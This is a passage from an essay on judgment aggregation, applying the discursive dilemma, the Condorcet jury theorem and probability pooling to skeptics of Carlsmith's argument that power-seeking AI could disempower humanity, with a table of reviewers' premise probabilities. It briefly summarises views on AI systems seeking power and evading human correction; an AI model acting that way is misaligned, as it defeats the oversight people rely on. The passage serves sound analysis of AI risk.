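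The 26% figure also requires each member's judgments of different premises to be independent, which is unlikely. People who doubt one step of the case for AI risk may well be more inclined to doubt others. If so, more members accept all six premises or reject several, and the two procedures disagree less often. The procedures also agree in almost every large group if each member is more likely than not to reject some particular premise, because a majority then rejects both that premise and the conclusion.

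### What List and Pettit proved

These examples all use majority voting, so a different rule might seem to solve the problem. The theorem in List and Pettit's 2002 paper excludes a large class of alternatives. It applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Each person's judgments have to meet three standards:

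- They are complete: for every proposition under discussion, the person accepts either it or its negation.
- They are consistent: the person never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- They are deductively closed: the person accepts every proposition under discussion that follows from the ones they already accept.

A rule for combining judgments takes everyone's judgments and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit ask for a rule with these properties:

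- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments that meet the three standards.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap judgments with each other, so nobody's opinion has extra weight.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

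The theorem states that no rule with all three properties always returns group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The contract case is enough to prove this for three people. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Judges A and C accept P, judges B and C accept Q, and judges A and B accept "not both", so each proposition has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means the group's verdict can't depend on who the supporters are, and systematicity means it can't depend on which proposition they support. The group must therefore accept all three or none.

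Suppose the group accepts P, Q, and "not both P and Q". "P and Q" follows from the first two, so by deductive closure the group accepts that too. This contradicts "not both P and Q", so the group's judgments are inconsistent.

Suppose instead that the group accepts none of them. Completeness requires it to accept either "not both" or "P and Q", and it doesn't accept "not both", so it has to accept "P and Q". It then has to accept P, which follows from "P and Q", and this contradicts the supposition. Both options therefore fail, and universal domain prevents the rule from excluding this combination of judgments, which completes the proof.

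List and Pettit extend the proof to larger groups. For an odd number of people, they add pairs in which one person accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to "not both", so the three still have equal support. For an even number, they arrange the judgments so that "P and Q" and its negation have equally many supporters. The group then has to accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves its judgments incomplete.

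The proof does not rely on majority voting, so it also covers two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and stranger ones, such as those List mentions that depend on whether an odd or even number of people support a proposition. Suppose a group accepts whatever an odd number of its members support. This works for the three AI critics, because the group rejects each premise, which two critics support, and accepts that the premises are not all true, which all three support. But in the contract case, a group using the same rule rejects P, rejects Q and accepts "P and Q", which only Judge C supports. The theorem shows only that every rule of this kind fails for some set of opinions, so a rule may still work for others.

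The result resembles one familiar to economists. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two theorems in a sequel with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, and conclude that neither is a straightforward consequence of the other.

To avoid the impossibility, a group must give up at least one of the conditions. Systematicity is the easiest to question. Mongin thinks it has no moral or rational appeal of its own and that theorists can defend it only on technical grounds. Later theorems replace it with a weaker condition, independence, which lets a group use different rules for different propositions as long as its verdict on each depends only on members' views of that proposition. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains that independence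 protects groups against manipulation, since nobody can change the verdict on one proposition by adding or removing others. With some further conditions, an impossibility still follows for many sets of connected propositions, so dropping systematicity alone doesn't always help.

### Voting on the premises

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. Its results are consistent as long as the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true. With the three critics, however, the group would declare the argument for AI risk sound even though every member disagrees.

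Pettit still prefers this procedure where it is feasible. He wants people to be able to question a group's decisions, and they can do that only if the group has reasons it stands by. He compares a group that votes only on conclusions to a person who wants a car, thinks a Volvo would be the best to buy and then declines to buy it. Neither the person nor the group can explain the decision. The argument is good when applied to governments and employers, which owe explanations to the people they have power over. It has less force for a collection of skeptics who never agreed to act together.

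Pettit accepts that the procedure can give bad results. In an example he takes from Kornhauser and Sager, a convicted person deserves a new trial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Each ground for a retrial fails two to one, although two of the three judges think the person deserves a retrial. One of Pettit's remedies is to dismiss a ground only if all the judges reject it, because refusing a deserved retrial is the worse mistake. By the same standard, a group mainly worried about overlooking a flaw in the AI argument would keep all three critics' objections open.

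List and Pettit point out the further difficulty that people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is very confident that the argument fails can reason backward and conclude that one of its steps must be false. The procedure doesn't allow for this, since it always derives the conclusion from the premises.

The outcome also depends on how finely the argument is divided. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If the three critics vote on these premises without changing their views, the first still passes by two votes to one. The second fails by two votes to one, because the alignment critic thinks the machines would be harmless and the oversight critic thinks people would stop them. So the premise-based procedure now rejects the argument.

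The same three people, with the same opinions, thus endorse the argument if it is divided into three steps but reject it if it is divided into two. Independence would prevent this kind of manipulation. Even if most skeptics did accept each of Carlsmith's premises, that would partly reflect how Carlsmith chose to divide the argument.

A group could try to keep the procedure but require that it never overrule a unanimous verdict. Mongin presents a theorem showing that this often fails. For some sets of closely connected propositions, a rule that settles each premise separately and never overrules a unanimous verdict on any proposition has to let one person decide all the premises. Majority voting can meet the requirement in simpler cases, such as when the judges in the contract case take the law as given and vote only on whether there was a contract and a breach. If all the judges reject liability,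 each must deny at least one of these two premises, so the premises cannot both win majorities. With three premises, majority voting can overrule a unanimous verdict.

### Voting on the conclusion

The conclusion-based procedure avoids the theorem by not putting the premises to a vote. If the only question is whether the argument is sound, the three critics vote no, and the group has no verdicts on the premises for this to contradict. List sees some value in this, because people with very different outlooks can agree on what to do without endorsing each other's reasons. An atheist may vote to protect a habitat but object if the official reason is respect for God's creation.

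The drawback is that the group has no reasons to give, so it has no basis for choosing among the different policies that the three survival stories require.

The group could restore consistency by keeping its verdict and giving up one of the premises. But each premise passed by the same margin, so the votes provide no basis for choosing which one to drop.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, reject the idea that premises should always come first. They imagine three policymakers considering a drastic cut in car emissions. All three agree that the cut is justified if severe warming is coming and no new technology will prevent it. The first accepts both premises and supports the cut. The second expects severe warming but thinks new technology will prevent it. The third doubts both that severe warming is coming and that such technology will appear. A majority accepts each premise,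 but the panel votes against the cut by two to one.

Kornhauser and Sager argue that the policy rests on just one more factual question, whether the community needs the cut to avoid disaster. They see no general reason to trust people's answers to small factual questions more than their answers to large ones. A policymaker may have good grounds, based on experience, for an overall judgment that doesn't divide neatly into parts. Similarly, a critic of the AI argument could be more confident that it has a flaw somewhere than that any particular step is flawed. Which procedure gives the right answer more often is a separate question that depends on how reliable the voters are.

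### Supermajorities and unequal votes

A group can also require a larger majority before it accepts a proposition. List and Pettit report that the group's judgments will be consistent if it accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, where k is the number of propositions it votes on, counting a proposition and its negation as one. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted proposition, so even if the group accepts k propositions, there are fewer rejections in total than members. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group does, and since that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

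The three critics vote on three premises and a conclusion, so a proposition needs more than three quarters of the votes, which here means all three. As a group, they accept that the premises are not all true but take no position on which one is false. With Carlsmith's six premises and a conclusion, the threshold is more than six sevenths, so a panel of 20 would need 18 votes. This route gives up completeness, and List and Pettit warn that in most situations a group that needed such wide agreement would be unable to get anything done. Deductive closure can also fail, because the group may accept several propositions while too few members accept something that follows from them. If the group accepts the consequence anyway, it violates systematicity.

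Giving some people more votes guarantees complete and consistent results only if one person has enough votes to decide everything. If one judge in the contract case has three votes and the others have two each, any two judges can still outvote the third, so the court still contradicts itself. If one judge has four votes and the others have one each, that judge decides everything. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved a more general result. In Mongin's statement of their theorem, which assumes universal domain, every systematic rule that always gives complete and consistent results is a dictatorship. A group that drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions must therefore adopt all of one member's opinions. If the three critics did this, their collective view would be that of the plateau critic, the alignment critic or the oversight critic.

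List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement, in which one person can settle matters only when the votes conflict. This also gives up some systematicity, but it is closer to how boards of directors work.

### Critics who fit on a line

The remaining route restricts the combinations of opinions that the rule has to handle. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, defines a condition called unidimensional alignment. A group meets it if its members can line up so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The dividing point can differ between propositions, but the order of the people has to stay the same.

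If the group has an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then on the majority side of every question. The majority's opinions are the same as that person's, so they are consistent if that person is. With an even number, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept, and questions on which these two disagree end in a tie.

The three AI critics fail this test. The plateau critic alone rejects the first premise, the alignment critic alone rejects the second, and the oversight critic alone rejects the third. A critic who is alone on a premise must stand at one end of the line, because in the middle they would have opponents on both sides. All three critics therefore need an end, but a line has only two. The judges in the contract case fail for the same reason, since each is alone on one of the three questions.

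Skeptics who differ only in how much they doubt would pass this test. Suppose one rejects only the third premise, another rejects the second and third, and another rejects all three. We can line them up in that order, and the majority agrees with the middle skeptic that powerful AI will come but would be neither hostile nor unstoppable.

Critics with crossed objections can still be part of such a group. For example, one critic might reject only the first premise, another only the second, and a third, placed between them, both, while all three accept that people could not stop hostile AI. The majority then rejects both disputed premises and the argument, with no contradiction. The critics at the two ends disagree about both premises, but they are linked by someone the original trio lacks, a critic who shares both objections.

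List notes that alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. Suppose three people out of five accept the whole argument, a fourth rejects only the first premise, and a fifth rejects only the second. The five can't be lined up in the required way, because the two who reject the argument would be at opposite ends. The majority judgments are still consistent, because the same three people form a majority on every proposition.

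List and Pettit raise the possibility that discussion could bring people's views into line, and List cites some evidence that deliberation can make preferences more structured in this way, though not always. Discussion might persuade the plateau critic that the alignment critic also has a point, or it might equally end without changing either critic's mind.

### A reader is not a committee

The theorem is about rules for groups that have to issue joint opinions. A reader weighing the critics only needs consistent opinions of their own. The reader can also give some critics more weight than others, perhaps because they have studied the question for years, and can trust the same critic on one premise and not on another.

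This freedom can reverse the result. Suppose each of the three critics knows the most about the premise they reject: the plateau critic about AI capabilities, the alignment critic about machine goals and the oversight critic about control. A reader who defers to the expert on each premise rejects all three, while a reader who goes with the majority on each accepts all three. Both readers are consistent, and List and Pettit's theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

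The theorem also doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. Someone who says "the skeptics themselves accept every premise" is using the premise-based procedure, and someone who says "every skeptic rejects the argument" is using the conclusion-based one. Logic alone shows only that either all three critics are wrong about the argument as a whole, or a majority of them is wrong about at least one premise.

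List and Pettit assume that everyone has an opinion on every proposition, but most of the critics discussed above didn't mention several of Carlsmith's premises. Allowing for such gaps doesn't weaken the theorem, because a rule that has to handle incomplete opinions still has to handle complete ones. But the gaps prevent anyone from determining the majority verdict on each premise from the published record without guessing what many critics think.

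Finally, List and Pettit deal only with acceptance and rejection, deliberately leaving aside degrees of confidence. A reader who uses credences instead might give each of the three premises a probability of two thirds and treat them as independent, which gives all three together a probability of about 30%. That reader can consistently think that each premise is probably true and that the argument is probably unsound, just as someone can expect each ticket in a lottery to lose while knowing that one will win.

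## Whether votes on premises or on the conclusion find the truth

When the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give opposite answers, which one is more likely to be right depends on how reliable the voters are. The standard tool for studying this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785.

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each person has the same probability of judging the question correctly, called their competence, and it is above one half. Their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. By the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With a competence of 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and 98%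 of the time in a group of 101.

The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A few tosses may well give more tails than heads, but a hundred will almost certainly give more heads. Estimates of quantities can work similarly. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes an experiment, reported by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which about 800 people at an English agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, although the average guesser was much further off.

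### Five voters and two premises

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses Condorcet's theorem to compare the two procedures. In its model, every voter is equally competent on both premises, and a voter who gets one premise wrong is no more likely to get the other wrong. *Democracy and Argument* sets out the model more briefly.

Suppose five people with a competence of 0.6 assess an argument with two premises. The chance that a majority judges a given premise correctly is the sum of three cases:

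- All five are right: 0.6^5 = 0.078
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 = 0.259
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 = 0.346

If each of five voters independently has a 0.6 chance of accepting a true premise, the chance that at least three accept it is 0.683. When both premises are true, the premise-based procedure gives the right answer only if a majority accepts each of them, which has a probability of 0.683 × 0.683, or about 47%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a voter accepts the argument only after accepting both premises, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The same calculation with 0.36 in place of 0.6 gives only a 25% chance that at least three of the five accept the argument.

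If one premise is false, the premise-based procedure goes wrong only when majorities accept both the true premise (probability 0.683) and the false one (0.317). This happens 22% of the time, so the procedure is right 78% of the time. Each voter accepts the whole argument with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and at least three of the five do so only 9% of the time. The conclusion-based procedure is therefore right 91% of the time.

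| | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 47% | 25% |
| One premise true | 78% | 91% |
| Neither premise true | 90% | 97% |

The conclusion-based procedure does well on unsound arguments largely because it rejects most arguments, sound or unsound. If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, a panel that rejected every argument without reading it would be right 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the conclusion-based procedure and 73% for the premise-based procedure.

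A listener therefore learns little from a rejection by such a panel. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that both premises are true and a 50% chance that exactly one is. If the panel votes on the conclusion and rejects the argument, the listener's confidence that it is sound should fall only to 45%. If the panel accepts it, that confidence should rise to 73%, because acceptance is rarer and depends more on whether the premises are true.

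Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is right more often in most cases. The conclusion-based procedure does better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are likely to be false. Group size makes a large difference. If both premises are true and 101 people with a competence of 0.6 vote, the premise-based procedure is right 96% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure less than 1% of the time.

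The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compared how often each procedure accepts an unsound argument and how often it rejects a sound one. They proved that, in this model, the premise-based procedure is better if both errors count equally, for any group size and any level of member competence above one half. Otherwise, either procedure can be better. In the five-voter example with one false premise, the conclusion-based procedure becomes better once accepting an unsound argument is considered about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. People who worry more about dismissing a real danger than about a false alarm therefore have a reason to vote on the premises.

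### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reject an unsound argument for the wrong reasons. If the first premise is true and the second is false, a majority might deny the first and accept the second. The group would then be right to reject the argument but wrong about both premises.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculated how often each procedure gives the right answer for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure does so when a majority is right about each premise, which happens 47% of the time with the five voters, whichever premises are true. The conclusion-based procedure does so when most of the voters are each right about both premises, which happens 25% of the time. When one premise is false, the conclusion-based procedure gives the right answer 91% of the time, but for the right reasons only 25% of the time.

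By this standard, the premise-based procedure is never worse than voting on the conclusion. If most voters are right about both premises, then most are right about each, but the reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities need not be the same people.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, consider this comparison unfair because it counts the conclusion-based procedure as wrong whenever no single view of the premises has more than half the votes. The group could instead adopt the most popular view, so Hartmann and Sprenger tested the premise-based procedure against a rule that does this. In the five-voter example, the new rule is right about both premises 44% of the time, close to the premise-based procedure's 47%.

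Hartmann and Sprenger proved that the premise-based procedure is the best of all unbiased rules at judging every premise correctly, provided that each voter's competence, the chance of judging a premise correctly, is above one half. A rule is unbiased if it treats each premise and its negation alike. The proof first assumes that every combination of true and false premises is equally likely before the vote. Since each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, the votes give most support to the combination that agrees with the majority on each premise, which is the one the premise-based procedure picks. An unbiased rule is equally accurate whichever combination is true, so the result holds even if some combinations were more likely beforehand. Hartmann and Sprenger add that the advantage is often small, and that the group may end up with a set of views that hardly any member holds.

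Rejecting the AI risk argument for the wrong reasons can cause harm, even if the conclusion is right. A group that wrongly thinks alignment is easy, for example, might neglect the oversight that is really keeping people safe.

### Why most people may reject a long argument that is sound

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, extended the comparison to any number of premises. Suppose a voter judges each of n true premises separately and has competence p on each. The voter accepts the argument only by being right n times in a row, which has a probability of p^n. Most voters in a large group will accept the argument only if

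p^n > 1/2, which means p > (1/2)^(1/n)

This is why the limit given earlier for six premises is about 0.89. It rises to 0.97 for twenty premises. In a large group with a competence of 0.8, only 26% of members would accept a sound six-premise argument, so the group would reject it by nearly three to one.

If one of the six premises is false, the share who accept the argument falls to 0.8^5 × 0.2, or about 7%. Most people in a large group would therefore reject the argument whether or not it is sound, so a majority against it is almost no evidence about its soundness. The size of the minority is more informative, since 26% would accept the argument if all six premises were true. Separate votes on the premises are even more informative, because support for the false premise would be about 20%, compared with 80% for each of the others.

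Widespread rejection of an argument as long as Carlsmith's can therefore be weak evidence against it. Even a sensible, unbiased voter has six chances to wrongly deny a premise, and one such mistake is enough to make them reject a sound argument.

List points to a real vote with a similar pattern. In 1990, Californians voted on three related environmental propositions, and majorities accepted two and rejected the third. In a study of a sample of the voters, fewer than 6% had voted for that combination.

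These figures again hold only if a voter's judgments of different premises are independent. List also considers the opposite case, in which the people who are right about one premise are right about all the others, so competence on the whole argument is the same as competence on a single premise. A group with a competence of 0.8 would then accept a sound argument by four to one, and widespread rejection of an argument would be strong evidence that it was flawed. Real critics probably fall between these extremes.

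### Asking only the skeptics

Condorcet's theorem applies to everyone who votes, including people who accept the argument. Skeptics are only those who reject it, so each of them denies at least one premise. When the argument is short, this makes skeptics much less likely than voters overall to accept a given premise. If both premises of a two-premise argument are true and competence is 0.6, about 38% of skeptics accept any given premise, compared with 60% of all voters.

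With six premises the distortion is smaller. If all six are true and competence is 0.8, 73% of those who reject the argument still accept any given premise, because most of them deny only one or two. If one premise is false, only 14% of those who reject the argument accept it, while 79% accept each of the others. In this model, objections concentrate on a false premise if there is one, so scattered objections from many skeptics, with majority support for every premise, would be evidence in the argument's favor.

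Real objections to the AI argument may not be scattered in this way. Of the eight positions compared earlier, four dispute Disempowerment in some form, and none rejects Possibility outright. But those critics were not a random sample, and they left many premises unmentioned. According to *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, earlier work on accuracy did not allow for such gaps.

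### When the majority is wrong about the premises

The case for trusting majorities on the premises relies on independent errors, but people who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. Evidence that misleads one voter will probably mislead others too. For example, Todd found that almost everyone, including the best forecasters, underestimated recent AI progress. A large majority against Possibility a few years ago might therefore have reflected a single shared mistake.

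In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) describe a related fault of majority voting, which gives too much weight to widely known evidence. If a hundred people reject a premise because they have all read the same essay, a vote counts that essay a hundred times. Discussion can reduce the problem by spreading evidence that only a few people have, but Dietrich and Spiekermann also identify four kinds of case in which discussion makes majorities less reliable.

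Shared evidence also limits how much a larger group can help. Suppose the evidence on a premise points the right way 70% of the time and is misleading the other 30%. Each person has an 80% chance of being right in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, or 62% on average. The majority of a huge group is then right only 70% of the time, because most people are misled when the evidence is misleading. If their errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would imply that the majority is almost always right. If the evidence were misleading independently for each of six premises, even a huge group would be right about all six only 12% of the time.

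If competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With a competence of 0.4, a majority of five is right about a premise 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2%. Hartmann and Sprenger's result also reverses, so the premise-based procedure is less likely to get every premise right than adopting the most popular complete view. Competence this low is plausible where familiar experience misleads people, as it might about a technology unlike any before it.

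Some premises may have no correct answer for voters to find. Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, depends partly on the value of future lives and of humanity's possible successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is controversial whether moral judgments can be factually correct. If they can't, the theorem doesn't apply to the moral part of that premise.

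Finally, the calculation for long arguments assumes that people judge an argument one premise at a time. Some people may see directly that an argument fails, as an engineer may know that a perpetual-motion machine won't work before finding the fault in its design. If 101 people judged the soundness of the whole argument directly and independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, their majority would be right 98% of the time. A majority vote against the argument would then be strong evidence that it was unsound, however many premises it had.

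## Combining probabilities from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report

A yes-or-no vote counts a critic who gives a premise a 49% probability the same as one who gives it 1%. Probabilities preserve that difference, but combining them, which theorists call pooling, can produce a figure that no critic accepts. Suppose an alignment critic gives a 90% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive and a 10% chance that it would destroy humanity if it did, while a plateau critic gives 10% and 90%. Both critics put the conclusion at 9%, the product of their two numbers. Averaging their answers for each premise gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, nearly three times what either critic believes.

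So averaging first and multiplying afterwards can give a different answer from multiplying first and averaging afterwards. For two premises, the difference is a quantity called the covariance:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is positive if people who give one premise a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too, and negative if they tend to give it a low one. For these two critics it is −0.16, so the average probability of the conclusion is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If one critic had instead given 0.9 to both premises and the other 0.1 to both, the covariance would be +0.16 and the average conclusion would be 41%. The premise averages would still multiply to 25%, so those averages alone don't distinguish two critics who doubt different premises from one who doubts both and one who accepts both.

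To choose between the two answers, suppose the listener trusts both critics equally at first and then learns that powerful AI has arrived. The alignment critic had given this a probability nine times higher than the plateau critic had, so the listener should now trust the alignment critic nine times as much. The chance of destruction given powerful AI is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Multiplying this by the listener's initial 50% probability of powerful AI gives 9% again. The 25% figure makes sense only if the plateau critic's mistake about capabilities would be no reason to doubt that critic's view of what powerful machines would do. That could be true, since the two subjects require different knowledge.

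### Pooling the premises first

Averaging the reviewers' probabilities for each premise is the probabilistic counterpart of the premise-based procedure. Dietrich and List (2017) analyze this approach in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The group first gives each premise a probability that depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise. These probabilities limit the ones the group can give to other claims, but rarely determine them. If two premises each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how they are related. Multiplying them to get 0.25 assumes that the premises are independent, or that the second probability is conditional on the first premise being true, as in Carlsmith's argument.

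A group can have reason to abandon the 9% figure even though both critics agree on it. Dietrich and List argue that a consensus about a claim that rests on other claims can be "spurious", because people may agree on it without agreeing on its basis. They are discussing cases where everyone is certain, but the point applies here too, since each critic reaches 9% using a number that the other considers badly wrong.

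A group that wants to keep such agreements has few ways to combine its members' probabilities. Suppose there are three or more logically independent premises and the group must preserve any claim that all its members are certain of, including claims about combinations of premises. Dietrich and List prove that the pooled probability of each premise must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. This is still much better than with yes-or-no judgments, where similar conditions force the group to let one person decide every premise.

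The requirement of equal weights conflicts with deferring to specialists. Suppose one person is certain that a first premise is true and a second is false, and another person is certain of the reverse. Each is then certain that at least one premise is false. A listener who gives the first person 90% of the weight on the first premise and the second person 90% of the weight on the second assigns each premise a probability of 0.9, so the probability that both are true must be at least 0.8. A listener who trusts each critic most on that critic's own subject must therefore be willing to overrule critics who unanimously reject the conclusion.

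### Nine sets of probabilities

Carlsmith asked other researchers to review his report, and twelve of the reviews give probabilities. These date from 2021 to 2023, so they reflect views from before the recent advances in AI. Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise and for the overall risk of existential catastrophe by 2070. Of the other three, one merged several premises, one gave no probability for Alignment Difficulty, and one gave none for Catastrophe.

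The table lists the nine from the lowest overall estimate to the highest, in percent. The probability of each premise after Possibility is conditional on the premises before it.

| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
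| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Median of all nine | 65 | 80 | 65 | 63 | 50 | 90 | 3.5 |
| Median of the five lowest | 55 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 75 | 0.5 |

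The reviewers' median (middle) probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 9.6%, but their median overall estimate is 3.5%. Replacing each reviewer's overall estimate with the product of that reviewer's own six probabilities still gives a median of 3.5%, so the difference isn't due to reviewers estimating the total by intuition.

Five of the six premises each get a probability above 50% from most of the nine reviewers: seven for Possibility, six for Incentives, five each for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, and eight for Catastrophe. Only one of the nine, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives more than 50% to the conclusion.

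Disempowerment is the exception, with four reviewers putting it above 50%, three below, and two at exactly 50%. If we count those two as abstaining, the premise passes by four votes to three and the group has a complete discursive dilemma, with a majority for every premise and an overwhelming majority against the conclusion. If we count them as not accepting the premise, it lacks a majority and there is no dilemma.

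### Where the skeptical reviewers disagree

The nine include people who are very worried about AI, so the five lowest estimates are a better guide to skeptics. Their premise medians multiply to about 1.6%, and their median overall estimate is 0.5%. Each of them has a premise that they doubt most:

- Thorstad gives Alignment Difficulty 0.1%. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would find power useful, and he also doubts that any disempowerment would be permanent.
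- Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gives Alignment Difficulty 15%. He thinks it may turn out to be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner gives Disempowerment 20%. He expects people to be able to correct misbehaving systems, with help from other AI systems, good cybersecurity and control over computing power.
- The anonymous reviewer gives Power-Seeking 10%, expecting early warnings and feedback to prevent large failures.
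- The philosopher Christian Tarsney also doubts Power-Seeking most, but much more mildly, at 40%.

Some reviewers strongly doubt premises that others find likely. The anonymous reviewer thinks alignment will probably be hard (80%) and that a large failure would probably end in disempowerment (90%). Thorstad gives those two premises 0.1% and 0.5%. If the earlier premises hold, Aschenbrenner expects large failures but trusts people to recover from them, while the anonymous reviewer considers such failures unlikely.

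However, three of the five skeptics put Alignment Difficulty below 50%, three put Power-Seeking below 50% and three put Disempowerment below 50%, though not always the same three. A majority vote on each premise would therefore reject the argument, as would a vote on the conclusion, so the disagreements among these skeptics don't support the argument.

### Long arguments and scattered doubts

Two effects lower the panel's confidence in the conclusion, and only one of them involves disagreement. The other is that several steps can each be fairly probable while the chance that all of them hold is low. The philosopher Ben Levinstein and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, both give every premise at least 50%, yet they consistently give the conclusion only 12% and 9% respectively. A panel of nine people who all agreed with Levinstein would think most of the premises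 more likely than not and the conclusion unlikely, even though none of their objections were incompatible.

The other effect comes from differences between people. A median doesn't depend on how extreme the lowest answers are. If the anonymous reviewer raised Power-Seeking from 10% to 60%, the panel's median for that premise would stay at 63%, but the product of that reviewer's own numbers would rise from about 2% to about 14%. When several people each strongly doubt a different premise, the medians can leave out all of those doubts, even though each doubt lowers that person's own conclusion.

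For the nine reviewers, multiplication matters more than the differences between them. The median probabilities for the premises range from 50% to 90%, and their product is 9.6%. Differences between reviewers account for the further drop to 3.5%. Even if the reviewers had not doubted different premises, a majority would have favored each premise and a majority would have rejected the conclusion.

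Even that second drop depends on using medians. With means, the order reverses. The mean premise probabilities multiply to 5.6%, while the mean overall estimate is 13.6%. Some reviewers, such as Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, give high probabilities to nearly every premise, and multiplying each reviewer's own answers keeps those high values together, which raises the mean of the products. Kokotajlo's 65% is more than half the sum of the overall estimates, but the order stays reversed without it, at 4.0% and 7.2%. Among the five skeptics, the two methods give almost the same result, at 1.4% and 1.3%.

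The reviewers' probabilities are therefore poor evidence that scattered doubts make people reject an argument whose steps they collectively accept, because whether that effect appears depends on how the nine reviewers' answers are summarized. With either summary, multiplying the probabilities of six uncertain steps still makes the conclusion less likely than any single step.

### A lottery with three tickets

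Lifland gives each of the six premises a probability of at least 65% and the conclusion 30%. If he had to answer yes or no, and said yes to anything he considered more likely than not, he would accept every premise and reject the conclusion that follows from them. One person would then have produced the same contradiction as a divided committee.

Philosophers know this as the lottery paradox. In a lottery with three tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a two-thirds chance of losing. Someone who accepts whatever is more likely than not will accept that the first ticket will lose, that the second will lose and that the third will lose, and also that one of them will win.

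Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn connected this to group decisions in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (2007). They used work on the lottery paradox to prove an impossibility theorem similar to List and Pettit's. Their theorem relies on different assumptions about the propositions and opinions involved, but it also covers rules that don't settle each proposition separately.

Suppose each of the three imagined critics is certain that the premise they reject is false and that the other two are true. If a listener gives each critic a one-third chance of being right, the result is exactly the three-ticket lottery, with the false premise as the winning ticket. Each premise has a two-thirds chance of being true, but there is no chance that all three are.

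This also explains why averaging can preserve a unanimous rejection when voting can't. The averages allow the listener to be certain that one of the premises is false, whereas the median probability of each premise is 100%, which makes the conclusion certain. Multiplying the averages gives 30%, but that wrongly treats the premises as independent, when the critics' views imply that if two of them are true, the third is false.

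A listener who sticks to probabilities avoids the paradox, but can no longer infer that a conclusion is probably true just because each of its premises is. So if a skeptic says that each step in the case for AI risk is plausible, a defender can't use those concessions to show that the skeptic should find the whole case plausible.

### The superforecasters

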